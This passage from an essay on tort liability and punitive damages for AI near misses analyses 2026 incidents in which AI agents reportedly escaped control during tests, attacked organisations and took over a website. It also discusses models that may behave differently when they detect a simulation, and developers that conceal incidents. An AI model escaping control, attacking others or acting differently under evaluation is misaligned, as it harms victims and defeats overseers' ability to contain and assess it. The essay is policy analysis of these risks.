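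If every order of magnitude between the two ends of the range is equally likely, the median award is $32 million and the mean is $145 million. A developer deciding in early 2026 how carefully to run its tests had little reason to expect to pay that much. If it saw a 1% chance of a $1.5 billion fine, the expected cost was $15 million, about a tenth of the mean award, so k was about 0.1. Lawsuits also damage a company's reputation, and Ramakrishnan cites evidence suggesting that this deters companies more than the money does. Even so, the charge was probably too low. It would have been too high only if the true chance of catastrophe was close to the bottom of the range.

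#### What could narrow the range

It is hard to estimate the chance of a catastrophe from the number of past incidents. If each of 80 losses of control had the same chance of causing a catastrophe, and none did, we could be 95% confident that the chance was below about one in 27, which doesn't rule out a chance as high as one in a thousand. Lotz mentions reports of tens of thousands of possible cases of problematic behavior by AI agents. If there were 30,000 and all were equally dangerous, we could be equally confident that the chance was below one in 10,000, which would put the award below $100 million. But most of these cases were probably minor, and the newest models may be more dangerous than those involved in earlier incidents.

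Evaluators could also rerun the tests in a sealed environment and count how often the agents attempt something far worse. About 3,000 runs without such an attempt would suggest that the chance per run is below one in a thousand, but showing that it is below one in a million would take about 3 million runs. The results would be misleading if the model behaved differently when it detected a simulation.

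A third method is to divide the path to catastrophe into steps and estimate the chance of each. Suppose the agents had a 1% chance of attempting something that could cause a catastrophe, a 10% chance of being capable of it, and a 10% chance that nobody would stop them in time. The overall chance would be one in 10,000, and the award would be $100 million. If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors are independent, the award is likely to be between about $15 million and $670 million, a 45-fold range compared with the original 1,000-fold one.

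The incidents are evidence about the last step, the chance that nobody would have stopped a worse attack. An estimate of 10% looks too low, since OpenAI learned of a multi-day attack only when the victim told it. Raising the estimate to 50% raises the award to $500 million. There is less evidence about the first step. To estimate it, experts would need to study the agents' records and find out how the agents chose their targets and what made them stop.

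A court would also have to ask what OpenAI could have known before the tests. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the attack. Those warnings made another escape foreseeable, so they support a higher estimate for the July tests than for the first ones that went wrong. They are weaker evidence of whether an escape would become a catastrophe.

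The court should charge the developer for this risk only once. If 80 incidents came from the same testing program, an award of $100 million for each would add up to $8 billion, 80 times the correct charge. Weil's formula avoids this by dividing one total among all the victims, but only if the court knows about all the incidents. The developer has most of that information.

### When awards discourage testing and disclosure

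When a company studies its product's dangers, it creates evidence that plaintiffs can use against it, as General Motors and Chrysler found. Ramakrishnan thinks this problem is worse for AI than for drugs or cars, because regulators can require drug and car companies to test their products and report what they find. Society also depends on AI developers to discover risks that hardly anyone else can study.

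In the California suit, the state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents. OpenAI says it has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the affected organizations. It also says the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found. If OpenAI is right, its competitors may conclude that it would have been safer saying less. Pennsylvania's attorney general announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that 15 states had joined in demanding more information.

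Companies have reasons to keep quiet about incidents even when they expect to pay little in damages. In May 2026, thousands of OpenAI agents took control of a German website, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). OpenAI sent the European Commission an incident report, but Collins accuses the company of keeping the episode from the public in *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* (2026). Punitive damages for near misses would give companies a large financial reason to stay silent, in addition to their existing fear of bad publicity.

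Heavy awards could also reduce testing, since the 2026 agents escaped during tests. If a developer pays for accidents in its laboratory but not for similar accidents after release, it can save money by skipping the tests and letting customers discover the problem. A developer should therefore never pay more for a near-miss in testing than for the same near-miss after release. But exempting tests entirely, as some lawyers think the AI Act does, would leave developers with too little reason to contain dangerous models.

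Two other effects could make a catastrophe more likely. Ramakrishnan points out that victims of a cyberattack can more easily trace it to a particular model if the developer runs the model on its own computers and keeps records. Publishing the weights makes tracing harder, so a developer that fears liability may choose to publish them, even though that is riskier. Strict liability does not discourage this choice, whereas a court applying negligence law could hold it against the developer.

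The second effect arises when a company is waiting for a judgment it cannot pay. Suppose a developer has $10 billion and expects to lose a $20 billion case. It could rush out a dangerous system that has a 20% chance of earning $30 billion. If the system earns that money, the owners keep $20 billion after paying the award. If it doesn't, they lose nothing more, because the judgment would have taken everything anyway. Ramakrishnan calls this gambling for resurrection.

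#### Why elasticity is not enough

A developer can also train its models to avoid small, visible misbehavior without making them less likely to cause a catastrophe. Weil accepts that liability could reward this, and so gives heavy weight in the formula to elasticity, the link between preventing the injury and preventing the catastrophe.

Elasticity depends on which precaution the court considers. Blocking the agents' access to Hugging Face would have prevented that attack and almost nothing else, so its elasticity is close to zero. Better monitoring of all the agents would also have reduced the risk of a serious escape, so its elasticity might be close to 1. A developer's lawyers would argue for using the first precaution, and the plaintiffs' lawyers would argue for the second.

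Weighting by elasticity also leaves the total award under Weil's formula unchanged. A court could instead multiply the whole award by elasticity. For an accident with an elasticity of 0.2, the developer would pay a fifth of the full award. It would have less reason to suppress such accidents, but it would not pay for the other four-fifths of the catastrophic risk.

The multiplier rule does more to discourage suppression. Suppose a system carries $2 billion of expected catastrophic harm and has a 50% chance of causing a near-miss. For the same cost, the developer can either suppress the visible misbehavior or improve the system's containment. Suppression lowers the chance of a near-miss to 5% but leaves the expected catastrophic harm at $2 billion, while better containment lowers the chance to 25% and the expected harm to $1 billion.

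| | No change | Suppression | Better containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected catastrophic harm | $2 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| Chance of a near-miss | 50% | 5% | 25% |
| Expected payment without the multiplier | $1 billion | $100 million | $250 million |
| Expected payment with the multiplier | $2 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| The same, if the developer has only $10 billion | $2 billion | $500 million | $1 billion |

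Without the multiplier, suppression saves the developer more than real safety work does. The multiplier removes that saving by raising the award after each near-miss from $4 billion to $40 billion. But a developer with $10 billion cannot pay that, so suppression becomes its cheapest choice again. The court would also have to find out how rare near-misses had become, and such a developer would want to hide that.

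#### Rewarding disclosure

One remedy is to reduce the award for near-misses that developers report. Suppose the correct award is $100 million and outsiders have a 10% chance of discovering an incident that the developer conceals. Concealment then costs the developer $10 million on average. For reporting to cost the same, a court would have to cut the award by 90%, which would lower k to 0.1.

The alternative is to set higher damages for concealed incidents. If the award is $100 million for a reported incident and $1 billion for a concealed one with a 10% chance of discovery, the developer expects to pay $100 million either way, and k stays at 1. Even a small discount for reporting would then make it the less expensive choice. This applies the multiplier rule to the chance of discovery instead of the chance of a lawsuit. It works only if the developer can pay the larger sum.

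Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages of this kind for developers that fail to report harm or to take reasonable steps to discover it. Without the second condition, a company could avoid the penalty by not monitoring its agents. He also suggests extra damages for developers that injure someone and had not employed independent experts to look for such risks. After a catastrophe, directors and officers could be personally liable for not employing those experts, which would give them a reason to act even if the company could never pay.

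However, these penalties would apply only after a successful lawsuit over an injury, so they would not cover a near-miss that left no one with a claim for compensation. Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability can fully overcome developers' incentive not to look for danger, and concludes that the law must require them to investigate risks and let independent parties check their work.

The EU's AI Office demanded more information from OpenAI and Anthropic after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). In California, SB 53 as enacted requires a developer to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, although a separate provision covers models that deceive their developer in ways that make a catastrophe materially more likely. Requiring reports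 of every serious escape would give courts some of the evidence they need to set damages for near misses, and regulators could use the same reports even if no court ever awarded such damages.
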